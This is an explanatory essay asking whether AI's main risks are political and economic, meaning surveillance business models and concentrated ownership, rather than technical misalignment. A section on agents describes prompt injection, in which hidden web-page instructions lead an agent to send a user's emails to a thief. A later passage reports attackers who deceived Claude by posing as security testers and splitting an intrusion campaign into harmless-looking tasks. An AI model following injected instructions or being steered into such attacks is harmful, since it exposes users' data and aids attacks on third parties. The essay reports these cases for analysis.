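# Is AI a surveillance industry whose main risks are political and economic rather than technical?

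## What do critics mean when they call AI a surveillance industry?

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems most people now encounter are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and records of behaviour, and use those patterns to write, classify, recommend or act. A handful of companies build the most capable systems. People who think AI is dangerous disagree about what makes it dangerous.

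Some critics argue that AI grew out of firms that profit from watching people, and that it endangers the public chiefly by making those firms and their customers more powerful. Their arguments differ, but these critics include Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal; Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School; Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects; and the journalist Karen Hao. Many technical safety researchers focus instead on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. At the extreme, they fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

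In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, resigned from Google and warned that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and learn to destroy humanity. Whittaker told Fast Company that Hinton was missing the point and that other threats were more pressing.

That reply reflects a view about how technology companies make money. The surveillance business model means earning money by collecting data about people and selling the ability to predict, target or influence them. A familiar example is a social network that is free to use and earns its money from advertisers. Critics who connect AI to this model usually make three claims at once. The origin claim is that modern AI exists because surveillance companies had gathered the data and computing power it needs. The use claim is that companies and governments use AI mainly to watch, classify and steer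 people. The priority claim is that AI's main risks come from who owns and deploys it, not from how the systems behave. A historian could in principle settle the origin claim, and a good survey of the market could settle the use claim. The priority claim is harder to settle because it involves weighing harms that people can already document against one that may or may not occur.

### Old methods, concentrated resources

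*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), a short essay in the computing magazine *interactions*, is the best-known statement of the origin claim. Whittaker had worked at Google for more than a decade and helped organise a staff walkout there in 2018, so the essay is partly an insider's account.

Whittaker begins by arguing that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came from data and compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. The standard example is AlexNet, a program that beat all earlier ones at recognising objects in photographs in 2012. Its underlying techniques dated from the late 1980s, but researchers now had more images and processing power to use with them.

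A few large technology companies hold most of the data and compute, so anyone who wants to do leading AI research needs their help. That dependence gives the companies influence over what researchers study and what they are willing to say in public. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the ties that Whittaker had in mind: industry money for doctoral students, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, to define "fairness". Public money does not necessarily loosen these ties. A US commission on AI and national security, which Whittaker described as full of technology executives, called in 2020 for "democratising" access to AI research. But if the state pays for computing time that academics buy from the same companies, the subsidy goes to those companies.

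Whittaker's precedent is the Cold War, when the US military paid for much of American science, shaped what universities produced and helped to punish scientists who dissented. She fears that industry now does the same, and that the public and its lawmakers will lose access to honest accounts of AI's downsides just when they need them. "Capture" in the title refers to this loss of independence among the people whose job is to criticise. But the precedent also complicates the claim about AI's origins. The Defense Department was arguably the first major investor in AI, decades before search engines sold advertising, so the field had a patron with quite different interests while it was developing the methods that later succeeded.

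University researchers also have a stronger claim to the breakthroughs of the 2010s than the essay's opening suggests. *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) credits academics with nearly all of AI's core technologies. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent years developing against the advice of colleagues and at some strain to her research budget, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. No surveillance company ran either project, but the companies very quickly saw the value of the result. Google hired all of AlexNet's creators, and Meta hired Yann LeCun, whose work in the 1980s lay behind their approach. Klyman and colleagues agree with Whittaker that the cost of building AI systems then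 rose so far that private firms came to dominate the field. It is therefore more defensible to say that surveillance companies turned a university discovery into an industry few others could afford to enter than to say that they produced modern AI.

Shah (2025) raises a different objection in a blog post that borrows the essay's title. OpenAI, the company most people associate with AI chatbots, began without decades of private data about users, and Anthropic and the French company Mistral also built competitive models. On this view, the boom looks more like a race between old and new firms to sell an expensive technology than a scheme by monopolists. Whittaker had already partly answered this objection in a conversation for the AI Now Institute, a research group she co-founded, when she said that OpenAI had to ally itself with Microsoft because it could not train its models without Microsoft's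 cloud. David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) extended the point to models that developers publish for anyone to adapt, and found that openness alone does not change the concentration of power.

That reply is convincing about compute but much less so about data. A company that rents out servers has power over its customers without needing to watch anyone, and the reply does not refute Shah's observation that leading models do not depend on decades of proprietary records. Shah also doubts that reliance on old methods is a fault. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has argued that methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly outlasted cleverer ones that build in human knowledge. If that is right, spending on compute is how the field advances.

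### From concentration to surveillance

An industry can be concentrated without being a surveillance industry, as steelmaking has been. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024), a keynote to a conference of security researchers, traces the link between concentration and surveillance to a decision about how to pay for the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as the source of revenue and put no limits on private data collection. Subscriptions and public funding were also under discussion. Advertisers pay more to reach people they know more about, so the framework rewarded companies for watching their users.

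When old AI techniques turned out to work with enough data and computing power, the advertising companies already had both. Whittaker calls what they built an extension of the surveillance business model for several reasons. The companies could immediately use AI for ad targeting and news feeds. Competition to train bigger models then pushed them to collect even more data about people's habits, health, finances and politics. The models also generate new data about people. For example, an employer's software might infer from the timing of an employee's emails that she is likely to resign. That inference may be false, but it is now on file and can affect her promotion. Whittaker told Space Daily that such output has the power to "classify, order and direct our lives" even when it is wrong. In a 2024 prize speech quoted by the magazine HOLO, she went further and described generative AI as primarily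 "a way of marketing the derivatives of mass surveillance".

The point about inference is the most durable of these because it does not depend on where the training data came from. A model trained entirely on licensed books could still infer things about the employee. But the point covers only systems that someone uses on people. A program that predicts the shape of proteins makes inferences without surveilling anyone. Whittaker's own keynote describes "AI" as a marketing term for a mix of techniques with little in common, which makes it difficult to say that AI as such is surveillance, or anything else.

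### How a search becomes something to sell

Whittaker's history explains why companies wanted data, and Zuboff adds a theory of what they do with it. She calls the resulting economic order surveillance capitalism and traces its invention to Google around 2001.

When someone types "knee pain after running" into Google, the company receives more than those words. Zuboff (2019) explains in *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance* that every query also produces data on how the person phrased and spelled it, which results she clicked, how long she stayed on them and where she was. In its first years Google treated this data as waste, then found that it could use it to improve search results and correct spelling. Zuboff calls this arrangement the behavioural value reinvestment cycle, in which all of the user's data went into improving the service and none was left over to sell.

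It also earned very little. After the dot-com crash investors wanted revenue, and Google began to use the same records for advertising. *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?* (Zuboff, 2019) describes two further steps. First, data beyond what is needed to improve the service becomes "behavioural surplus". Software then turns the surplus into a "prediction product", which here is an estimate of how likely the runner is to click on an advertisement for cushioned shoes. Shoe companies bid to act on the estimate, but they never receive her search history. Zuboff notes in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that this lets Google say it does not sell personal data. The shoe companies are the customers, and the runner is, in Zuboff's terms, the source of the raw material rather than the product. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

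Predictions improve with more data and more kinds of data, so a company that sells predictions always has a reason to collect more. Zuboff uses this to explain why data collection has spread from web pages into homes and cars, with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as a leading example. Whittaker is more guarded than Zuboff about how well the predictions work. She describes the idea that better surveillance lets advertisers shape opinion and behaviour as a theory, though one that "moves billions of dollars".

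In a long 2019 review, *Capitalism's new clothes*, the critic Evgeny Morozov attacked Zuboff's whole theory as circular. He argues that she explains the companies' conduct by the imperatives of surveillance capitalism and then uses that conduct as evidence that the imperatives exist, when ordinary competition for profit and market power would account for much of it. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) offers a possible reply. She argues that market power alone is too narrow a frame, because a company that makes its money from human behaviour also acquires powers of government, such as deciding what a society can know about itself. If Morozov is right, a ban on the trade in behavioural data would leave the same companies seeking the same dominance by other means, including AI.

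Zuboff's position on AI follows from her theory of surveillance capitalism and is less sweeping than Whittaker's. She writes that surveillance capitalism depends on machine intelligence but is distinct from it, and that the economic logic directs the technology. Her 2022 article describes the rise of AI dominance as a stage in the growth of surveillance capitalism, when a few firms come to control the production of knowledge by computer as well as the data. She argues that control over AI is one of several problems that specialists treat as separate crises but that share an economic cause. She proposes abolishing the extraction of behavioural data, because regulating it would leave that cause in place.

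Under Zuboff's theory, a chatbot company practices surveillance capitalism when it uses people's conversations to sell predictions about them to someone else. A company that charges a subscription and learns from conversations only to improve its answers is doing roughly what Google did in 1999.

### Mines, warehouses and empires

Crawford and Hao argue that data is one of several things AI companies take. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) traces the industry back to its physical sources. She visits a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where software sets the pace of human work. She also examines collections of police mugshots that researchers used to test face recognition without asking the people in them. She concludes that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", that it consists of minerals, energy, labour and other people's records, and that it mostly serves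 those who already hold power.

The method reveals much that talk of "the cloud" hides, but it is weaker at showing how much of the damage is due to AI. Most lithium goes into batteries, and most of those go into vehicles, so the Nevada mine is better evidence about the electrified economy than about machine learning. The mugshots are more direct evidence about AI, because the researchers took that material specifically to build and test it.

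For *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. She also travelled to places that supply the industry, including Kenya, where workers read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI's filters could learn to block it, and Chile, where residents fought a planned Google data centre over its water use. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they claim resources that are not theirs, such as artists' and writers' work; exploit labour; control the production of knowledge by employing most of the people who could check it; and justify all this with a civilising mission. Hao accepts that the companies do not practise the open violence of the old empires, so her comparison is limited to how they acquire things and how they justify it.

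The book's most serious factual error concerned water. Hao wrote that the Chilean data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of the surrounding municipality. In late 2025 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that the figure could not be right, and it turned out that litres had been confused with cubic metres. Hao acknowledged the mistake and promised to correct it. With the correct units, the data centre could use roughly as much water as the municipality's population. That would still be a heavy demand on a dry region, but it is a local planning dispute rather than a catastrophe. The error does not affect the testimony from Kenya, on which the charge of exploited labour depends.

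Surveillance is the core of the problem for Whittaker and Zuboff, while for Crawford and Hao it is one form of a wider extraction that would continue without it. The differences among the four are clearer from how they would judge a hypothetical company than from the terms they use. If a company trained its models on licensed text, made its money from subscriptions and kept no records of its users, Zuboff would have little to accuse it of. Whittaker would ask whose data centres it rented and what its customers were doing with the inferences. Crawford and Hao would still want to know who mined the metals and who labelled the training examples, and at what wage.

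### What the priority claim still needs

The opposite company would be one for which the origin claim and the use claim are both entirely true. It would have trained its model on what it learned by watching its users, and its customers would use the model to rank job applicants and aim advertisements. These facts would be good reasons to distrust the company, but they do not show whether its next, more capable model will do what the operators want, or whether they could stop it if it did not. A misaligned system would be dangerous whether it was run by this company, a university or a co-operative. Conversely, the priority claim might be true and the origin claim false if a government built AI without any commercial data and used it to entrench its own rule.

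So the priority claim needs another premise, and Whittaker supplies one in The Innovator's 2024 *Interview Of The Week*: "Technology is built by humans and controlled by humans". If owners always control their systems, every harm from AI traces back to somebody's decision, and who has power over those decisions matters most.

The interviewer had quoted Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, who used the phrase "alignment problem" to ask how a society can get technology that reflects the values it wants. Whittaker answered that this would first require moving decisions away from a handful of companies and towards the people most at risk from their products. That is a strong answer to Vestager's question, but safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean whether a system will pursue the aims its developers tried to give it. A democratically governed laboratory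 would face that problem too.

Whittaker's answer also concerns which remedy should come first, which is a separate question from which danger is largest. A safety researcher can agree that the pursuit of profit drives companies to release systems they do not understand, and even that reforming the companies has to come first, and still hold that the worst outcome is a system nobody can stop. Zuboff's argument from a common cause doesn't settle which danger is largest either, since two harms with one cause can differ enormously in scale. Ranking political and economic risks above technical ones depends on the premise that humans remain in control of what they build, which Whittaker treats as close to a truism and safety researchers doubt.

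## Is AI built on surveillance, paid for by it and used for it?

Researchers have come closest to measuring the claim that AI is used for surveillance in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, but their results differ widely. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cite them, then read 100 of each line by line. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and according to the final figures given by Nature Asia, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in that sample extracted data about humans. Yet CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found that less than 10% of vision papers from 2015 to 2019 were relevant to visual surveillance.

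Most of the gap comes from different definitions of surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering or attending to any data that someone could connect to other people.

| What the technology captures | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, often during everyday activities | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
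| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |

One paper in the third row describes splitting a scene into objects and illustrates this with a photograph of an office. Many readers would not call that surveillance. Without the last two rows, the totals fall to 71% of papers and 65% of patents. These are still large majorities, but even the remaining rows could include a system that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian.

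CSET asked a narrower question, about the surveillance of populations, so it left out broad search terms such as "video surveillance". It used software to search English-language papers for particular research tasks, such as facial recognition and crowd counting. These tasks accounted for about 5% to 8% of vision research across regions and years. Most vision research concerned general-purpose tasks, which CSET did not count even though makers of security cameras also benefit from better object recognition.

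The samples also differ. Every paper that Kalluri and colleagues read by hand had at least one patent citing it, so somebody had already found the research commercially interesting. However, they have a good answer to the charge that they counted innocent work, which is that researchers in this field often use "object" to cover people. One paper never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure includes the label "person sitting" in tiny print, so a keyword search would miss it.

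Their evidence of a trend is weaker. Among papers that patents cite, the share cited by at least one "surveillance patent", meaning one that contains a word from a list of surveillance terms, rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. Since applicants have good reason to list as many uses as they can, these terms are evidence of what they wanted to protect, not necessarily of what anyone built. The two studies are compatible, since a very large part of vision research could help someone watch people even if only a small part aims to do so.

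In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) identified 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of them. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties did not disclose them publicly. Garcia and Katirai count monitoring as surveillance only if it involves harm, coercion or unequal power, which is a stricter definition than Kalluri and colleagues use. But they classify whole companies, so a conglomerate with one defence contract among hundreds of businesses counts towards the 44%. It is also unclear how much of the 44% involves surveillance, because they label sponsors with both kinds of ties as military.

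None of this settles the matter for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A face-recognition program is designed for a particular use, whereas the same language model can summarise a novel or a year of somebody's intercepted messages, and its research papers would look identical in either case. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the technology for observing people on an industrial scale is already in widespread use. The article opens with an imagined crackdown in which US agencies match protesters' anonymous accounts to data they have legally bought. The scenario illustrates how language models could remove a long-standing limit on surveillance, which is that governments can collect more messages than their staff can read. Establishing how often agencies use the models this way would require evidence about government contracts and practice,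 which the vision studies do not provide.

### Where the text comes from

Whether language models are built on surveillance depends partly on what companies train them on. The leading developers no longer publish how much of their training data comes from each source, but older disclosures give some idea. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came from a filtered copy of the public web. Another 22% came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. About 82% of the mix for Meta's first Llama model, in 2023, came from web crawls. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, had gathered most of that web text, and neither company listed private user records among its sources.

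This counts against the strong version of the claim that AI grew out of surveillance. Whittaker's 2021 essay is right that the technique gives an advantage to whoever has the most data, but the decisive data for these models was public, and a start-up could download it. Critics can fairly say that the companies took it without asking, but taking an essay from a public website is different from recording how long its author spent looking at an advertisement.

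Since then, licensed text and data from developers' own users have become more important sources. Developers license text from publishers and from sites such as Reddit, though they do not say what share of training it makes up. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in the autumn of 2025. Both exclude business customers' data by default. Meta has trained on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The newest models may therefore draw more on observed behaviour than GPT-3 did, but developers have not published the figures needed to say how much more.

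The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, objects to describing AI as surveillance. It argues that tools that write code or generate images do not need personal data. A critic would probably answer that their training data contains it anyway. Human Rights Watch found in 2024 that LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images that developers used to train image generators, included links to photographs of identifiable Brazilian children. Collections of code also contain programmers' names and email addresses.

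That answer only partly rebuts the objection. If a developer could remove every child's photograph and still have a working image generator, personal data was incidental to the product, but it is essential to a system that predicts which employee will resign. The think tank's examples therefore give further reason to doubt that AI as such is surveillance, but they don't weaken the narrower claim that companies have been careless with other people's records.

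### How European regulators treat the models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even when it is public, so European law offers a test of how much personal data is in a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how the law applies in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data in the training set from the model and that ordinary queries would bring such data out, whether or not the user intended it. A developer cannot claim that a model is anonymous just because it stores numbers instead of names. Regulators must decide case by case, taking into account every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

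If a company uses personal data to build or run a model, it needs a legal basis. Asking everyone on the web for consent is impractical, so companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", which involves three steps:

1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot or detecting fraud.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way of achieving it.
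3. The rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest.

The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts in a public forum may expect strangers to read the post but not a company to train a model on it. Measures such as filtering out names, or letting people object before training starts, can tip the balance in the company's favour. The board also said that if a developer builds a model unlawfully but later makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, although regulators can still punish the original breach.

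Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, before the opinion existed. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had told people too little about it. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, but the annulment left the board's three-step test in place.

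That test has proved easier for companies to meet than some campaigners hoped. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on public posts and refused to stop it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. European institutions have thus rejected the idea that public data is free for any use, but they have not treated training on it as surveillance that the law should forbid. Zuboff goes further and proposes abolishing the extraction of behavioural data.

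### Who pays

Surveillance pays for AI at two of the four best-known American developers, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, roughly 98% of it from advertising. Alphabet took in about $403 billion, just under three quarters of it from advertising. Both companies use the proceeds to build data centres and train models.

OpenAI and Anthropic began by charging customers for the product they used, as ordinary software companies do, which doesn't require selling predictions about those customers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in 2024 that consumer subscriptions brought in about three quarters of its revenue. Anthropic said in 2025 that about 80% of its revenue came from business customers, and in February 2026 it promised to keep advertising out of its chatbot, Claude.

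But neither company could have grown to its present size on sales alone. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing for a stock-market listing. Google and Amazon are among its main investors as well as its suppliers, so some advertising money reaches Anthropic as investment. This supports Whittaker's argument about dependence much more than the charge of surveillance, because Google's investment gives it a financial interest in Claude's success but no right to Claude's conversations.

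Advertising in chatbots is more direct evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans. It matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, unless the user switches this off, to past chats. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never see the conversations. This protects privacy, as OpenAI says, but it also matches Zuboff's account of how Google sells predictions without selling the records behind them. Meta had already gone further in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the EU or the UK.

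Advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's business when the test began, but selling ads changes the company's incentives. A company funded by subscriptions gains little from knowing that a user is anxious about money, whereas one that sells advertising can charge advertisers more if it knows this. People also tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box.

### What an agent needs to know

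AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other programs and accounts, revive the claim that AI is used for surveillance, even for companies that sell no advertising. An agent asked to arrange dinner with a friend may read the user's messages to find out what the friend likes, check the calendar for a free evening and use a bank card to pay the deposit. It would be of little use without that access, so the product depends on personal data in a way that an image generator may not.

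Whittaker has made this her main warning. She told Fortune in November 2025 that an agent would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages, which "nullifies our reason for being". Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, explains how a prompt injection attack could exploit that access. A malicious website contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and send the user's emails to a thief. By June 2026 Whittaker was calling Microsoft's Copilot agents a backdoor. Constantin (2026), in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, reports her argument that agents with access to messages, calendars and credit cards amount to pervasive surveillance infrastructure.

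Signal acted on the warning in November 2026. Its encryption prevents anyone from reading a message in transit between phones, but the phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and Google's and Apple's newest assistants can read the screen. Whittaker (2026) announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would block screenshots on Apple's iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to capture the screen. Writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* as a useful barrier and noted that it is on by default.

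Whittaker admits that the barrier is crude. Users cannot take ordinary screenshots unless they switch the protection off, which exposes their friends' messages as well as their own. An agent might still find Signal's data in the phone's files, and Signal cannot yet offer the protection on Apple's desktop computers. Signal wants operating system makers to give every app a simple way to refuse access by AI, and to document what their assistants do with the data. Whittaker writes that Signal's developers spent months on forensic work trying to find that out, but she is cautiously optimistic about talks with Google and Apple.

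Companies dispute that their assistants read everything. Meta told journalists that its AI features in messaging apps run only when people choose to use them, and that the assistant can read only messages sent to it. Other providers process requests on the phone or in sealed parts of a data centre that are meant to keep even their own staff out. Whittaker replies that such designs still let the provider decide how much privacy people get.

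She is right about who decides, but access alone does not make a surveillance business. An agent that reads a calendar, books the table and keeps nothing watches its user roughly as a human secretary does. It would become part of the surveillance business model if its maker used what it read to sell predictions. The case for Signal's block doesn't depend on that, since a thief or a government could exploit the same access. The friend at the other end of the conversation never chose to use an agent and can't do much about it either.

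### Watching users to prevent misuse

In an interview recorded in October 2026 and published in November, Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, said that AI companies' efforts to stop misuse are building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. This charge applies even to a chatbot company with no advertisements and no agents. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Marlinspike describing a system that scores everything users do for "badness" and passes the worst cases to human reviewers. Marlinspike would rather monitor the models instead of the users. Developers would train narrow models to recognise one kind of bad behaviour each, and use them to check the general-purpose models.

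Marlinspike has a commercial interest here, since he sells Confer, a chatbot whose conversations he says only the user can read. But his description of the screening is broadly accurate, and the scale is new. Telephone companies do not ordinarily analyse what their customers say. Records that a company keeps for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted.

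The companies screen users because a capable model can help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon, and a single request often looks harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The attackers told the model that they were doing defensive security tests and divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic discovered the campaign through suspicious activity across accounts, then banned the accounts and alerted the victims.

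Marlinspike's alternative, checking models for bad tendencies, would have struggled with that case, because the model was doing what its users asked and had been deceived about why. Such checks are better suited to cases where the model itself misbehaves. They could reduce the need to watch users if developers trained models to refuse more, but then genuine security testers would lose a tool they need. Companies could also narrow the screening a lot, for example by deleting conversations that are not flagged and barring any other use of the rest. None of this would make the conversations private in Marlinspike's sense. If he cannot read what people write on Confer, a court that orders him to hand it over cannot read it either, but he also could not notice 30 break-ins being planned there.

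## Does the danger lie in who controls AI or in how it behaves?

The claim that AI's main risks are political and economic rather than technical depends on Whittaker's premise that humans control the technology they build. If she is right, the worst harms should come from systems that work as their owners intend. Safety researchers expect some of the worst harms to come from systems that do things no owner wanted, and there is now good evidence of both kinds of harm.

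In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue at length for looking first at who owns AI. They set aside whether ChatGPT is useful and ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They argue that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". One of AI Now's examples is surveillance pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about each shopper to set that shopper's price. When the price goes up, the algorithm is working as intended, and a more accurate one would charge the shopper more.

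Brennan and her co-authors also argued that many AI products do not work, and in mid-2025 they saw no prospect of a profitable use. That judgement now looks wrong, but their main argument does not depend on it, because a system that works gives its owner more power than one that doesn't.

They make five recommendations. Campaigners should show how the industry works against ordinary people's economic interests, and workers should organise to bargain over how employers use AI. Lawmakers should adopt a "zero trust" policy, which means banning the most harmful uses and no longer letting companies evaluate their own products. They also recommend connecting single-issue campaigns and pursuing public innovation that does not centre on AI.

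### Who can afford to build it

Few companies can pay for AI at today's scale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together the four spent about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this spending is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for much of the increase.

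Spending of this kind gives cloud companies power over the developers that rent computing from them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three such relationships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), FTC staff write that the investors received equity, some rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to continue the work if OpenAI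 disappeared.

The partnerships also covered data. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and at least one developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. The FTC staff say these products hold material that web crawlers can't reach, including the text of direct messages. So a developer that does no surveillance itself could still benefit from the surveillance business model through its investor. But the staff redacted much of the detail, and what remains describes plans rather than a transfer of anyone's private messages. They also did not find that any company had broken the law.

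Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its announcement that these partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need to compete. Andrew Ferguson, who replaced her three days after the vote to publish, dissented in part. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) stressed AI's "remarkable promise" for growth and productivity. Under Ferguson the FTC continued a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, but in July 2025 the White House told the agency to review earlier investigations that might burden AI innovation. That September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, a shift from who owns AI towards what it does to its users.

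Some evidence also counts against the claim that a few incumbents have closed the market. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the strongest public models, did not exist at the start of 2015, and OpenAI has since won the right to buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors. In September 2025, a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Chinese companies have published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones.

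The need for enough hardware is a major limit, and it leaves computing far more concentrated than the models themselves. But competition between developers does little for the shopper in AI Now's example, because she pays the price the shop sets, whichever of a dozen models it chooses.

### What owners choose

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology that makes workers more productive raises wages only if it gives them useful new things to do and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. The more common view is that wages rise because employers compete to hire more productive workers. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the owner's choice of how to use AI matters a great deal. A hospital could use it to replace the staff who read scans, to time how long each nurse spends with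 a patient, or to help nurses notice an infection early. The same model might do all three, and the hospital's managers decide which uses to pay for, usually without asking the nurses.

One of their historical cases is the British cotton industry, which they revisited in a 2024 article on the economist David Ricardo and the historian E. P. Thompson. First, spinning machines made yarn cheap, which created work for people who wove cloth at home on handlooms. Then factory owners installed power looms. Handloom weavers' earnings collapsed, and those who moved to the factories lost control of their hours and worked under close supervision. Wages rose broadly only later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more skilled labour and workers had gained unions and votes.

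Another economist, Robert Allen, had explained the same delay in 2009 without giving power much of a role. He estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. New machinery increased the demand for capital, so a larger share of income went to profits. Those profits paid for more investment, and once enough capital had built up, wages caught up with output. If Allen is right, wages would probably have risen eventually under quite different owners, though the sixty-year delay was longer than most working lives.

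The theory also rests on the assumption that the machine will do the job its owner has chosen, which was safe for power looms but may not be for AI.

### A customer that refused limits

Governments also want to decide what AI is used for. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the US military under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

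On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, and did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the same demands or risk the same label.

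Earlier, on 27 August, a federal court in California set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the government's record "slim". The appeals court did not dispute that ruling but held that it did not apply to the broader law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's designation under the broader law remains in force.

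The Pentagon has a serious argument that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the Trump administration. Many people who dislike mass surveillance would also be uneasy about a private company setting military policy. But "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, since American agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about people.

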